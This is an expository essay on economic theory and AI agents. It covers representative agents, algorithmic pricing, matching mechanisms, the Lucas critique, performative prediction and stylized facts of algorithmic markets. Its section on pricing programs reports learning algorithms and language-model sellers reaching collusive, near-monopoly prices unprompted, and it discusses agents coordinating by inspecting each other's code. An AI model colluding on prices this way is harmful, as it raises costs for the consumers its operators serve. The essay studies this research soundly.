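Many macroeconomists avoid the problem by treating the whole population as a single rational person, the representative individual. They adopted this approach partly to answer the Lucas critique, the objection that regularities in past data can fail when policy changes. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman argued that even if this individual's choices match the population's combined choices, the two may react differently to a new policy. The individual can even prefer one situation to another when every real person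 has the opposite preference. A model that fits one average AI shopper to past purchases could likewise mispredict how the actual AI shoppers would respond to a new policy.

### Programs that learn to set prices

In a double auction with many traders, a seller who asks too much loses the sale to someone else. When a few online shops or petrol stations post prices, they can watch each other for months. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market of this second kind. The programs ended up charging more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) calls the finding remarkable.

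John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes then showed that the outcome can depend on a detail of how the programs learn. Suppose two shops can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 5 if both charge the high price and 3 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 7 and the other earns 1. Each shop's program stores an estimate of what each price earns and picks the price with the higher estimate. Both shops currently charge the high price, and their programs' estimate for it is 5. The estimate for the low price is 3, because that is what each shop earned when both last charged it.

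If the programs learn only from the prices they charge, they will stay at the high price, because neither updates its estimate for the low price, which would now earn 7. If they also calculate what the price they didn't charge would have earned, both raise their estimate for the low price to 7 and switch to it. Each then earns 3, and neither switches back because charging the high price alone would earn only 1.

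Asker and colleagues compared two ways of learning in the same simulated market. Among programs designed to maximize only immediate profit, those that estimated what they would have earned at other prices reached competitive prices, while those that didn't could end up close to the monopoly price.

In the example, both kinds of program start with the same estimates and charge the same price on the first day, so an observer who measured only their current response rules couldn't tell which market would stay expensive. She would also have to measure how the programs change their estimates. She could do this without looking inside them, by feeding them invented sales records and seeing what they charge next, but the test would take much longer.

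Hadfield and Koh discuss two related explanations of high prices. Abada and Lambin suggest that programs collude because they experiment too little, and that forcing them to try other prices makes the market more competitive. In the example, trying the low price once would earn 7 and end the arrangement. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied programs that trade a financial asset in a noisy market. A program that trades aggressively and has bad luck may never do so again, and if this happens to every program, they all trade cautiously and share higher profits.

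Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that adopted it earned higher margins if they had competitors nearby, but not if they were alone. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Weaker competition fits this pattern better than improved demand forecasts, which should have helped lone stations as well. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, and they could not observe the algorithms.

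Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that sellers built on language models quickly reach prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless phrases in their prompts can substantially change how far above. Hadfield and Koh add that competing shops could collude without making an agreement if a company sold them agents that are good at keeping prices high.

Programs can also have options that people lack. Suppose each of the two shops submits a program that charges the high price if its rival's code is identical to its own, and the low price otherwise. A shop that submits anything else will face a low-priced rival and earn at most 3 instead of 5, so neither has a reason to deviate. Both can therefore charge the high price even if they meet only once, a case in which standard theory predicts the low price. Hadfield and Koh list this among possibilities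 that might require new theories of strategic behaviour.

### Matching without prices

Some markets, such as school admissions, allocate places without prices. Many use deferred acceptance. Each student applies to her first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and this continues until there are no new rejections. The result is stable, which means no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. The procedure is also strategy-proof for students, so none can gain by submitting a false list.

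These guarantees depend on the agents to different degrees. Suppose two schools have one place each, Ana and Ben both prefer the first school, and that school prefers Ana. If both submit honest lists, Ana gets the first school. If Ana's AI agent mistakenly lists the second school first, Ben gets the first school and Ana gets the second. This outcome is stable according to the submitted lists, as it would be for any lists, but Ana and the first school would both prefer to be matched with each other. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent this, because it ensures only that Ana can't gain from a false list, not that her agent will submit an accurate one.

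Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested formal matching procedures on agents built on language models. The agents represented people in job markets and in high-school and nursery admissions, and each participant could match with only one other. The procedures generally led to more stable and efficient outcomes than free negotiation between the agents. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments.

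However, truthfulness did not always follow the theory. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof procedure in which participants in effect swap their priorities at different schools, did not always produce more honest reports than a modified version of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. If the agents were honest because they had worked out that lying doesn't pay, we would expect more honest reports under the strategy-proof procedure. Perhaps they are honest largely out of habit, in which case a new model or a different prompt could change how honest they are even if the rules stay the same.

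An honest agent may still misunderstand its owner. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population, but each is a slightly inaccurate representation of its owner. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by relying on the clones.

### Mistakes that don't cancel

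Hadfield and Koh caution against treating AI agents as the ideal consumers of economic theory, even though several experiments have found that language models choose as if they were maximizing expected utility. They point to evidence that the models' preferences are not stable, and they warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Small differences from human behaviour can also grow when many agents respond to each other.

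In a large market, prices still reflect what people want if agents' errors are independent and average out to zero, although individual owners may get the wrong goods. Becker's random shoppers produced an orderly average because they chose separately. But agents that run on the same model are likely to share errors, which don't cancel however many agents there are. If they all favour the same marketplace, for instance, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

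We can test whether the rules determine an outcome by keeping the rules and replacing the agents. By this test, the rules largely determine the efficiency of a double auction, provided that traders avoid losses, keep making offers and don't all wait for someone else to go first. Deferred acceptance always produces a match that is stable on the submitted lists, whoever submits them. The spread on an exchange also seems to follow from the order flow, whatever the traders' reasons for their orders. But the rules don't determine the price that a few competing sellers charge, since a change in how their pricing programs learn can move it from competitive to nearly monopolistic. How traders divide the gains also depends on their strategies, and how truthfully agents report their preferences seems to depend on the model. A regulator could therefore choose auction rules without knowing much about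 the bidders, but would need to test how pricing programs learn and retest them after each update.

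## Why do regularities fail when someone acts on them?

A regulator can make an accurate macro-level theory false by acting on it. The best-known case is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British data from 1861 to 1913, when wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment. Other economists found a similar relation between unemployment and inflation, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by tolerating higher inflation. But in the 1970s, many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

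### The Lucas critique

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such a relation depends on what people expect, and that a policy designed to exploit it changes what they expect. A simple version, with every quantity in percent, is

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5).

Suppose unemployment has moved between 3% and 7% for decades, while people have always expected inflation of 2%. The records then show 3% inflation in years with 3% unemployment, and 1% inflation in years with 7% unemployment. An analyst concludes that the government can hold unemployment at 3% forever for one extra point of inflation. The government tries this, and people start to expect whatever inflation was in the previous year:

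| Year | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The analyst's forecast is right for one year. If the government then lets unemployment return to 5%, inflation stays at 5%, and getting it back to 2% takes three years of 7% unemployment. The equation above holds throughout, but the shorter relation between inflation and unemployment alone fails. It had worked only because expectations had never moved.

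Lucas assumed that people look ahead instead of expecting last year's inflation to repeat. If they understand that the government is now aiming for 3% inflation, they expect 3% immediately, and unemployment never falls.

The policy can also change the slope of the relation. In Lucas's model, a firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises, it has to guess whether its product has become more valuable, which would justify producing more, or whether all prices are rising. Total output then rises above its normal level by

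*w* × β × (price level − expected price level), with *w* = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

Here β is how strongly firms respond to a rise in their relative price, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what firms expect. If τ² and σ² are both 1, *w* is 1/2. If the government keeps surprising people and σ² rises to 9, *w* falls to 1/10, so a surprise of the same size raises output by a fifth as much.

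A policy can also have a larger effect than past data suggest. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax credits affect investment, assuming that firms believe each credit is permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon will hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that if a credit typically lasts one year and returns after five, its effect could be about 4.5 times the estimate, though he thought a model with realistic delays would give a somewhat smaller figure.

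In general, he wrote the economy as

*y*<sub>t+1</sub> = *F*(*y*<sub>t</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>, θ(λ), ε<sub>t</sub>),

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* the government's actions, λ its policy rule, ε chance, and θ the numbers that describe how people respond. Data from one policy reveal θ only for that λ. The same aggregates may therefore need a different macro-level theory under each policy.

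Lucas accepted that the models of his day were good at short-term forecasting, partly because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors. He denied that this success was evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. He thought people's responses to a policy change would be predictable only if the government made the change by adopting rules that people understood.

The history of the Phillips curve is more complicated than the theory. Vansteenberghe (2026) recounts in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* that Phillips called his own policy conclusions tentative, and that James Forder has argued that the story that economists believed in a simple trade-off until critics refuted it was invented later.

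### Measures that become targets

Unlike workers who ask for higher wages because they expect inflation, some people want to change the statistic itself because someone rewards them for it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become less informative once someone uses it as a target.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) simulated a bank that scores loan applicants on features such as how many credit lines they have open. The applicants change these features to look safer, but their chance of defaulting stays the same. Every applicant changes a given feature by the same amount, so the bank can correct for the change by updating its model.

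Gaming does more damage when some applicants do it more than others. Suppose half of all applicants have six credit lines and default 20% of the time, while the other half have four and default 10% of the time. If everyone closes two lines, the bank only needs to learn that applicants with four lines now default 20% of the time and those with two default 10%. But if only the riskier applicants close two, everyone has four lines and the average default rate is 15%. The bank then can't use the number of lines to tell riskier applicants from safer ones, however often it updates its model.

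In Lucas's mechanism, people's actual wages and hiring decisions change when a government exploits the Phillips curve. Applicants who close credit lines, by contrast, change the bank's measure of their risk but not the risk itself. The bank therefore needs a measure that is harder to fake, and a better theory of borrowers' expectations about the economy would not help it much.

### Predictions that change outcomes

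A bank's model can affect a borrower who has never heard of it and does nothing in response. If the model predicts a high risk of default, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative. Their mathematical framework also covers cases in which people game the model or revise their plans.

Say that a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time on cheap loans, and that each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk:

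actual rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted rate.

If the bank predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, 15% do. When it retrains its model on the new data, it predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. Each further round brings the prediction closer to 20%, where it would match the outcome.

A prediction of 20% is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best prediction for the data that its own use produces. More formally, let *D*(*m*) be the distribution of data that results from using model *m*. Then *m* is stable if

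*m* = the model *m*′ that minimizes the average loss of *m*′ on *D*(*m*),

where the loss measures the size of the errors. A bank with a stable model has no reason to retrain it.

Whether retraining reaches such a point depends mainly on how strongly the world reacts. Perdomo and colleagues let ε stand for the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the model. They also assume that the loss is smooth and curves upwards everywhere, with β limiting how quickly its slope changes and γ measuring its minimum curvature. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if

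ε < γ/β.

When the task is to predict a single number and errors are squared, β equals γ, and the condition is that outcomes change by less than the prediction does. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

Traffic forecasts can defeat themselves because drivers avoid roads where they expect delays, and epidemic forecasts can fail in a similar way. Suppose a traffic delay would be 30 minutes if nobody expected one, and falls by 1.5 minutes for each minute in the forecast. A forecast of 12 minutes would come true. But if the forecaster starts at 10 and then always predicts the latest delay, the forecasts go from 10 to 15 to 7.5, and the swings grow until the road alternates between empty and jammed. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards the latest delay each time, the forecasts go from 10 to 12.5 to about 11.9 and settle at 12. *When Predictions Shape Reality*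 (2026), a review of this research, describes a variant of retraining that prevents large jumps for this reason. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to any online learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

A stable prediction can still be a bad one. In the loan example, half of the defaults at the stable point happen because the bank predicted them. Stability also doesn't guarantee small errors. If each extra point of predicted risk added 0.8 points of actual risk, retraining would settle at 50%, where default is as likely as repayment and the average squared error is larger than for any other prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge to the worst possible model in this sense.

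This approach is attractive for macro-level theories because the forecaster doesn't need to know why people react. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the approach replaces assumptions about people's goals with an assumption that their reactions change smoothly. A forecaster could find a stable prediction by trial and error without modelling individual drivers. However, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same distribution of data each time it is used. This assumption fails if drivers learn to distrust the forecast. It would also fail if AI agents learned from earlier forecasts or ran on a new underlying model.

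### What happened to published stock predictors

If a study shows that a certain kind of stock earns unusually high returns, investors can buy it until the price has risen enough to remove the advantage. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how far this happens. They collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. For each one, they ranked stocks by the predictor and calculated the return from buying the fifth that it favoured and betting against the fifth at the other end. They then compared three periods, using data up to 2013:

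| Period | Average length in months | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 | 0.264% |

In a regression that allows for differences between predictors, the decline is 26% before publication and 58% after it. Readers of the published article can't have caused the 26% decline, so McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on how much luck or selective searching had inflated the original results. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictor from the publication.

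Several details support this. After publication, trading in the relevant stocks increased, and so did bets against stocks predicted to do poorly. Returns fell less where exploiting the predictor was risky or expensive. The predictors also kept some of their value, as we would expect if trading costs stop investors from removing the whole advantage.

The decline is well established, but its cause is less certain. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) compared published predictors with ones that a computer picked from 29,000 candidate strategies solely for their past performance. The two groups had similar returns after the original sample periods. If unpublished strategies fade about as much as published ones, publication may not be the cause. Traders could have found the patterns themselves, or many patterns may have been partly luck. *Why and how systematic strategies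 decay* reports that more recently published strategies lose more of their risk-adjusted performance, which fits both explanations. The other important variables in its analysis point to luck.

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* finds that predictors with a risk-based explanation faded at least as much as the others. This is puzzling, because if a stock earns more for being riskier, publicity shouldn't matter. Investors who learn about the higher return still won't want the risk. Either those explanations were often wrong, or knowing why a regularity exists is less reason to expect it to last than economists had hoped.

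### How often is the Lucas critique the real problem?

The econometrician David Hendry argues in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* that forecasts mostly fail because of large, unanticipated shifts, such as a jump in the average level of some variable. In the Phillips curve example, an oil shock that added three points to inflation at every level of unemployment would ruin the forecasts even if nobody reacted to policy. Oil prices did rise sharply in the 1970s, so the breakdown of the Phillips curve doesn't by itself show that Lucas was right. Hendry adds that when such shifts can happen, people can't know the true model of the economy, and sensible people use forecasting rules that recover quickly from surprises. These rules might not change much when policy does.

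Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the economics literature in the 1990s for evidence that the critique matters in practice and found almost none. But the tests may have been too weak to find it. A common method checks whether an equation's coefficients stayed the same when policy changed. Vansteenberghe describes a disagreement about such tests. Glenn Rudebusch found that the critique had only modest practical importance and doubted that weak tests explained this result, while Jesper Lindé found that one such test cannot detect the problem in samples as small as economists usually have.

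The Phillips curve may be an example. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argue that it became flatter in the data because central banks became better at controlling inflation. Suppose a disturbance would add one point to inflation in the equation above, and the central bank raises unemployment by two points to cancel it, so inflation stays at 2%. If the bank always succeeds, inflation in the data will be 2% at every level of unemployment. An analyst may then conclude that unemployment has no effect on inflation, even though the bank relies on that effect every time it acts. This can happen without any change in people's expectations. The analyst can't find the relation from the aggregates alone and would also need to know what the bank was reacting to.

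Small policy changes are probably less likely than large ones to break a regularity. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that past estimates remain usable when a change is so modest that the public would take a long time to notice it. This seems reasonable for people, but AI agents that monitor prices all day might notice sooner.

### Looking for parts that policy leaves alone

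The standard remedy is to model what policy doesn't change. People's willingness to save for later, their taste for leisure and the technology available to firms should be much the same under a new interest-rate rule. Economists estimate these, then use the estimates to calculate how people would behave under the new rule. Central banks use large models of this type, known as dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models.

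The remedy works only if these features are stable. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) argues that relationships at the level of individuals also depend on the wider economy. Data from a single policy can't show whether the features are stable. The remedy also has a mixed record. According to Vansteenberghe, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models with forward-looking people were less stable across policy changes than simpler, purely backward-looking models.

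Some researchers think that learning agents avoid the Lucas critique. *The AI Economist* (2021), which used reinforcement learning to design taxes for a simulated economy, claims to avoid it because the simulated workers adapt to each tax. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) claims more cautiously that agents built on language models are less exposed to the critique than simulated agents with fixed rules, because they can respond flexibly to a new situation. Both claims are about simulations. To support a theory of real workers, simulated agents must also adapt to a new policy in the way real workers would.

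If the AI agents are the population of interest, that problem disappears. The owner of a pricing program that learns from profits knows its goal and learning method exactly, while economists don't know any shopper that well. Hard limits on an agent's spending or on how many messages it can send also stay in place when a regulator changes the rules. The preferences of language models seem less dependable, since Hadfield and Koh cite evidence that they are unstable. But a developer can run copies of an agent under the old and new policies and compare their behavior. This could replace much of the theory, as long as the agents behave the same way in a trial as in use and nobody replaces the underlying model in the meantime.

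### Can a transformer predict across a policy change?

Alternatively, a sufficiently flexible program could learn the stable structure from data without any economic theory. In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, arpitrage and Imas tested this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. They simulated an economy from a standard model of inflation, output and interest rates, trained the transformer on the simulated data, then tested it on policy settings that were not in that data.

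The transformer's forecasts stayed close to the simulated economy. When arpitrage and Imas applied a sudden shock, the transformer usually got the direction of the initial effect right and the size roughly right, but it also predicted swings that didn't occur in the simulation. A linear regression on past values, similar to the methods Lucas criticized, had forecast errors about ten times as large. The comparison favoured the transformer because it received the new policy settings and the shocks as inputs. In a follow-up without these inputs, it still beat a standard statistical filter.

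In a harder test, Xu (2026, *DSGE as a Structured World Model*) trained several kinds of network under one policy and tested them under another in a range of simulated economies. The errors below are for the transformer, roughly in standard deviations of the variables under the training policy. Under that policy, the networks' errors were 0.08 or less.

| New policy | Trained on the old policy only | Trained on many policies |
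|---|---|---|
| Higher government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The errors are large where the new policy moves the economy to levels outside the network's training data. Lower entry costs, for example, raise the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units. A stricter central bank keeps the economy within the range of the training data, and the error is small, though still more than twice what it was under the old policy. This pattern fits Hendry's emphasis on shifts in averages better than the textbook version of Lucas, in which a new monetary policy rule is the classic example of a change that makes regularities fail. But Hendry is concerned with shifts that nobody expects, and Xu's came from the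 policies themselves.

Training on many policies helped a great deal, but the test policies fell within the range covered in training, so the result doesn't show that a network can predict the effects of a new kind of policy. The networks also predicted only one step ahead, and they received the next period's shocks as inputs.

*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) reports that, on real data, a transformer predicted the right range for interest rates 71% of the time, compared with 48% for a standard statistical model. Lucas considered this kind of short-term forecasting uninformative about new policies, and the comparison did not involve a policy change.

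Xu could generate data for every policy because the equations of the simulated economies were known, which isn't true of any real economy. A platform that hosts AI agents could produce such data without known equations by running copies of the agents under each candidate policy.

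## Did the statistical patterns of financial markets survive algorithmic trading?

Over about two decades, the US stock market replaced many of its components. *Is high-frequency trading inducing changes in market microstructure and dynamics?* (Smith, 2010) describes how electronic networks began matching buyers and sellers automatically in the 1990s. In 2000, exchanges began quoting prices in cents, which made trading easier for programs, and from 2005 a new rule required most trades to go through automatically at the best available price. By 2009, high-frequency trading, in which programs place many small orders very quickly, was the largest source of trading volume.

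If the large-scale patterns of a market depend little on who trades in it, they should have survived the shift to algorithmic trading. Economists call a statistical pattern that recurs across many markets and periods a stylized fact. The standard list is in *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001), which compiled eleven stylized facts from decades of earlier research. Cont argued that any realistic model of price changes should reproduce them.

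### Cont's eleven stylized facts

The facts concern returns. If *P*(*t*) is the price at time *t*, the return over an interval Δ*t* is

*r*(*t*) = ln *P*(*t*) − ln *P*(*t* − Δ*t*),

which is close to the percentage change. A rise from $100 to $102 is a return of 0.0198, or about 2%. The size of the return regardless of its direction, |*r*|, is a simple measure of volatility.

Four of the facts matter most here. One is that returns have almost no linear autocorrelation. This is the correlation between returns separated by a gap τ,

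*C*(τ) = corr(*r*(*t*), *r*(*t* + τ)),

and it is usually insignificant except at gaps of up to about 20 minutes. If a rise this morning made a rise this afternoon likely, traders would buy at once and the price would rise immediately.

Returns also have heavy tails, which means that very large moves are much more common than a normal distribution (the bell curve) predicts. For large *x*, the probability of a return larger than *x* falls roughly as

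Prob(|*r*| > *x*) ∝ *x*^(−α),

with α between 2 and 5 in most data. If α is 3, moves beyond ten standard deviations are 8 times rarer than moves beyond five. Under a normal distribution they are nearly 40 quadrillion times rarer.

The other two facts concern volatility. The first is volatility clustering: volatile days tend to follow volatile days, so the correlation between |*r*(*t*)| and |*r*(*t* + τ)| stays positive for several days. The second is that this correlation decays slowly, roughly in proportion to τ^(−β), with β between 0.2 and 0.4.

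The size of a market move can be predictable even when its direction isn't. Suppose a market is either calm, with daily moves of 1%, or volatile, with daily moves of 3%. A coin toss decides whether each move is up or down, and on nine days out of ten the market stays in the same state as the day before. Returns then have no autocorrelation, but the sizes of moves on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.8.

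The correlation in this toy market still decays too quickly. It falls to 0.11 after ten days and to almost zero after 100. With β = 0.3, a correlation that started at 0.8 would still be 0.4 after ten days and 0.2 after 100.

### A test on modern data

Cont's list came from many studies of different assets, and nobody had shown that any single stock displays all eleven facts. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2024) tested the facts on each of the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, using all reported trades from 18 October 2018 to 19 March 2019. By then, the median time between trades in Dow stocks had fallen from an average of 23.1 seconds in 1993–1998 to about 694 microseconds, a factor of roughly 33,000.

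For comparison, they simulated 100 price histories with random, normally distributed returns. They counted a fact as supported if the stocks consistently showed the pattern and the simulated prices did not.

| Stylized fact | What it claims | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| No linear autocorrelation | Past returns barely help to predict later ones | Yes |
| Heavy tails | Very large moves are far more common than under a normal distribution | Yes |
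| Aggregational Gaussianity | Over longer intervals, returns look more like a normal distribution | Yes |
| Conditional heavy tails | Some excess of large moves remains after correcting for current volatility | Yes |
| Gain/loss asymmetry | Prices have large falls but no equally large rises | No |
| Intermittency | Large moves come in irregular bursts | Yes |
| Volatility clustering | Volatile periods tend to follow volatile periods | Yes |
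| Slow decay | The correlation between sizes of moves fades slowly | Yes |
| Asymmetry in timescales | Volatility over long intervals predicts volatility over short ones better than the reverse | No |
| Leverage effect | Volatility is higher when returns are negative | No |
| Volume/volatility correlation | More shares change hands when prices are volatile | Yes, per minute but not per trade |

Some of the eight supported facts held by a wide margin. Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a normal distribution, ranged from 10 to more than 1,000 for one-minute returns. To test whether extreme returns came in bursts, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues counted how many of the most extreme 1% of one-minute returns fell in each half-hour. If extreme returns were independent, the variance of this count would be about equal to its average. In the data, the variance was 2.6 to 4.7 times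 the average.

The three failures may have little to do with algorithms. Each measured effect was positive for some stocks and negative for others. Earlier research had mostly found them in stock indices or in daily data pooled across many stocks. Gain/loss asymmetry, for instance, had appeared in indices but not in individual stocks.

An index can have an asymmetry between gains and losses that none of its stocks has. Suppose each of 100 stocks rises 10% on one day, falls 10% on another, and is otherwise unchanged. If each rises on a different day but all fall on the same day, the index never gains more than about 0.1% in a day but loses 10% on the day they all fall.

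The leverage effect is similar. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and colleagues reported in 2001 that it was stronger in the daily prices of indexes than in those of individual stocks. Bouchaud, Pierre Blanc and Jonathan Donier later found no significant leverage effect in five-minute returns from 2000 to 2009. So a test on individual stocks within the trading day might well have failed in the 1990s too. Finding out would require running the same test on data from before algorithmic trading, which would also be the best way to check whether the other eight facts held equally well then.

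The facts also appear outside Dow stocks. In 2025 Safari and colleagues used about 150 years of data, along with cryptocurrencies, and found support for seven of them. In *Stylized Facts of High-Frequency Bitcoin Time Series* (2024), Tang, Arias-Calluari and colleagues studied Bitcoin prices from 2019 to 2022 and found heavy tails, a rapid decay in the autocorrelation of returns and a power-law decay in the autocorrelation of absolute returns. Bitcoin trades around the clock and has no central bank or company behind it, so these patterns don't seem to depend on the institutions of a stock exchange.

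### The price impact of large orders

Most stylized facts are qualitative, but one regularity outside Cont's list comes with a precise number. When someone buys a large quantity of a stock, the price tends to rise as a result. The square-root law gives the average size of this move:

*I* = *c* × σ × (*Q*/*V*)^δ, with δ ≈ 1/2.

Here *I* is the price move, *Q* the size of the order, *V* the stock's daily trading volume, σ its daily volatility, and *c* a constant near 1. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2% and *c* = 0.84, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.17%. An order four times as large moves it only twice as much, by about 0.34%.

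Physicists have long disagreed about whether δ is exactly 1/2 everywhere or varies with the details of each market. Settling this required precise estimates for hundreds of stocks, but most earlier studies had used data from individual hedge funds. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, obtained the records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. They treated each trader's unbroken run of purchases, or of sales, as a single order, because institutions usually split a large order into many small ones.

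Across 2,299 data points, each a stock in one of two periods, δ averaged 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071. Applying the same method to simulated prices for which δ was exactly 1/2 also gave an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The shortfall from 1/2 therefore looks like a bias in the method, and chance explains most of the variation between stocks.

They repeated the analysis for 1,293 active traders and found an average exponent of 0.493. The exponent varied more across traders than across stocks, with a standard deviation of 0.177, but the simulation again produced nearly as much variation. The exponent thus seems to be the same for traders with different strategies, presumably because it depends on how the rest of the market responds to an order and not on why someone placed it.

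Two prominent models had predicted that δ would differ between stocks, depending on the distribution of large orders' sizes or of the number of pieces traders split them into. Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship.

Sato and Kanazawa's finding that Tokyo stocks have the same δ is the closest thing in finance to the universality that physicists found in magnets and fluids, though their survey covers only one exchange. But the stocks have different values of *c*, which an investor needs to estimate what a large order will cost, just as fluids with the same exponents have different critical temperatures. Sato and Kanazawa leave open whether *c* changes when an exchange changes its rules. They also didn't compare programs with people, or the years before algorithmic trading with the years after, so their result is evidence that the exponent is the same for many kinds of trader, but not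 that it survived automation.

### What changed

Other regularities changed considerably as markets sped up. Earlier research had found a tail exponent α of about 3 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in 1984–1996. *Stock market return distributions* (Drożdż, Forczek and colleagues, 2007) found a value of 4.12 for one-minute returns between May 2004 and May 2006. A tenfold larger move is 1,000 times rarer if α is 3, but about 13,000 times rarer if α is 4.12. The German index had an exponent of 3.56 and the Polish one 4.28. *The market efficiency in the stock markets* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues) also found that the exponent rose over time, from around 2 to above 4, in US, Japanese and Korean indices.

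All these values except the lowest are well inside Cont's range of 2 to 5, so heavy tails survived as a stylized fact. But using the old exponent to estimate how often extreme moves occur would have given badly wrong results. A pattern defined loosely enough to hold for decades may be too imprecise for the calculations people want to make with it.

The autocorrelation in returns also became briefer. Drożdż and colleagues report that it took about 20 minutes to disappear in 1994–95, about 5 minutes in 1998–99, and 1 to 2 minutes in 2004–06. It's unclear whether this trend continued. In the 2018–19 data, the autocorrelation of one-minute returns took about eight minutes to become hard to distinguish from noise, but that figure is for individual stocks, while the 2004–06 figure is for indices.

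Tóth and Kertész, in *Increasing market efficiency*, studied a pattern that traders could have exploited more easily. In the early 1980s, when shares of the largest companies on the New York Stock Exchange rose, those of somewhat smaller companies tended to rise the next day. This next-day correlation was about 0.15 to 0.20, but by the late 1990s it was indistinguishable from zero. Among 190 heavily traded stocks, the typical delay between related price moves within the trading day also shortened between 1993 and 2003, and the stocks increasingly moved together within the same 100 seconds.

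The patterns that faded most clearly are those that help predict the direction of prices. We would expect this if traders compete to exploit them, as they seem to have done with the published stock predictors that McLean and Pontiff studied. A trader who knows that small stocks will follow large ones up tomorrow can buy the small ones today, which removes the lag. But if she knows only that tomorrow will be volatile, she can't tell whether to buy or sell the stock. She can bet on volatility through options, though that probably changes option prices more than it reduces the stock's volatility.

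The shift in tail exponents needs a different explanation. Yang and colleagues offer one based on a relative of the magnet model, in which each trader is a spin that points towards buying or selling. Traders also correct their opinions when the last price change surprised them. Weakening this correction gives simulated returns thinner tails and less autocorrelation. Yang and colleagues suggest that faster communication left real traders with less to correct. This is plausible, but they varied the strength of the correction in the model and did not measure it in real traders.

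Most of these changes began before high-frequency trading took off in 2005, so it can't have started them. Simpler trading programs may have contributed, but Tóth and Kertész attribute the changes to computers and faster information in general. None of these studies compares otherwise similar markets with and without algorithms, and in the US the spread of algorithms coincided with new rules, new exchanges and smaller price steps.

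Smith's own evidence coincides more closely with high-frequency trading. He measured how much money changed hands each second in 14 US stocks from 2002 to May 2009. If activity in one second is unrelated to activity in the next, fluctuations in the total over a period grow with the square root of its length (an exponent of 1/2), so a period 100 times as long has fluctuations 10 times as large. With an exponent of 0.7, they would be 25 times as large. In almost all the stocks, activity moved away from the square-root pattern towards longer-lasting bursts. The change coincided with the 2005 rule and a fall in average trade size, although other things were also changing in those years.

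### Price spikes within milliseconds

Markets can also develop new behaviour that a list of old patterns does not cover. In 2013 Neil Johnson and colleagues described what they called a new machine ecology, which operates faster than people can react. According to Ratliff-Crain and colleagues' summary of this work, algorithmic trading can move a price sharply up or down and nearly all the way back in less than the blink of an eye. These spikes are much briefer than the flash crash of 2010.

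In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the spikes they studied. They concluded that most such spikes can occur without programs reacting to each other in a rapid spiral.

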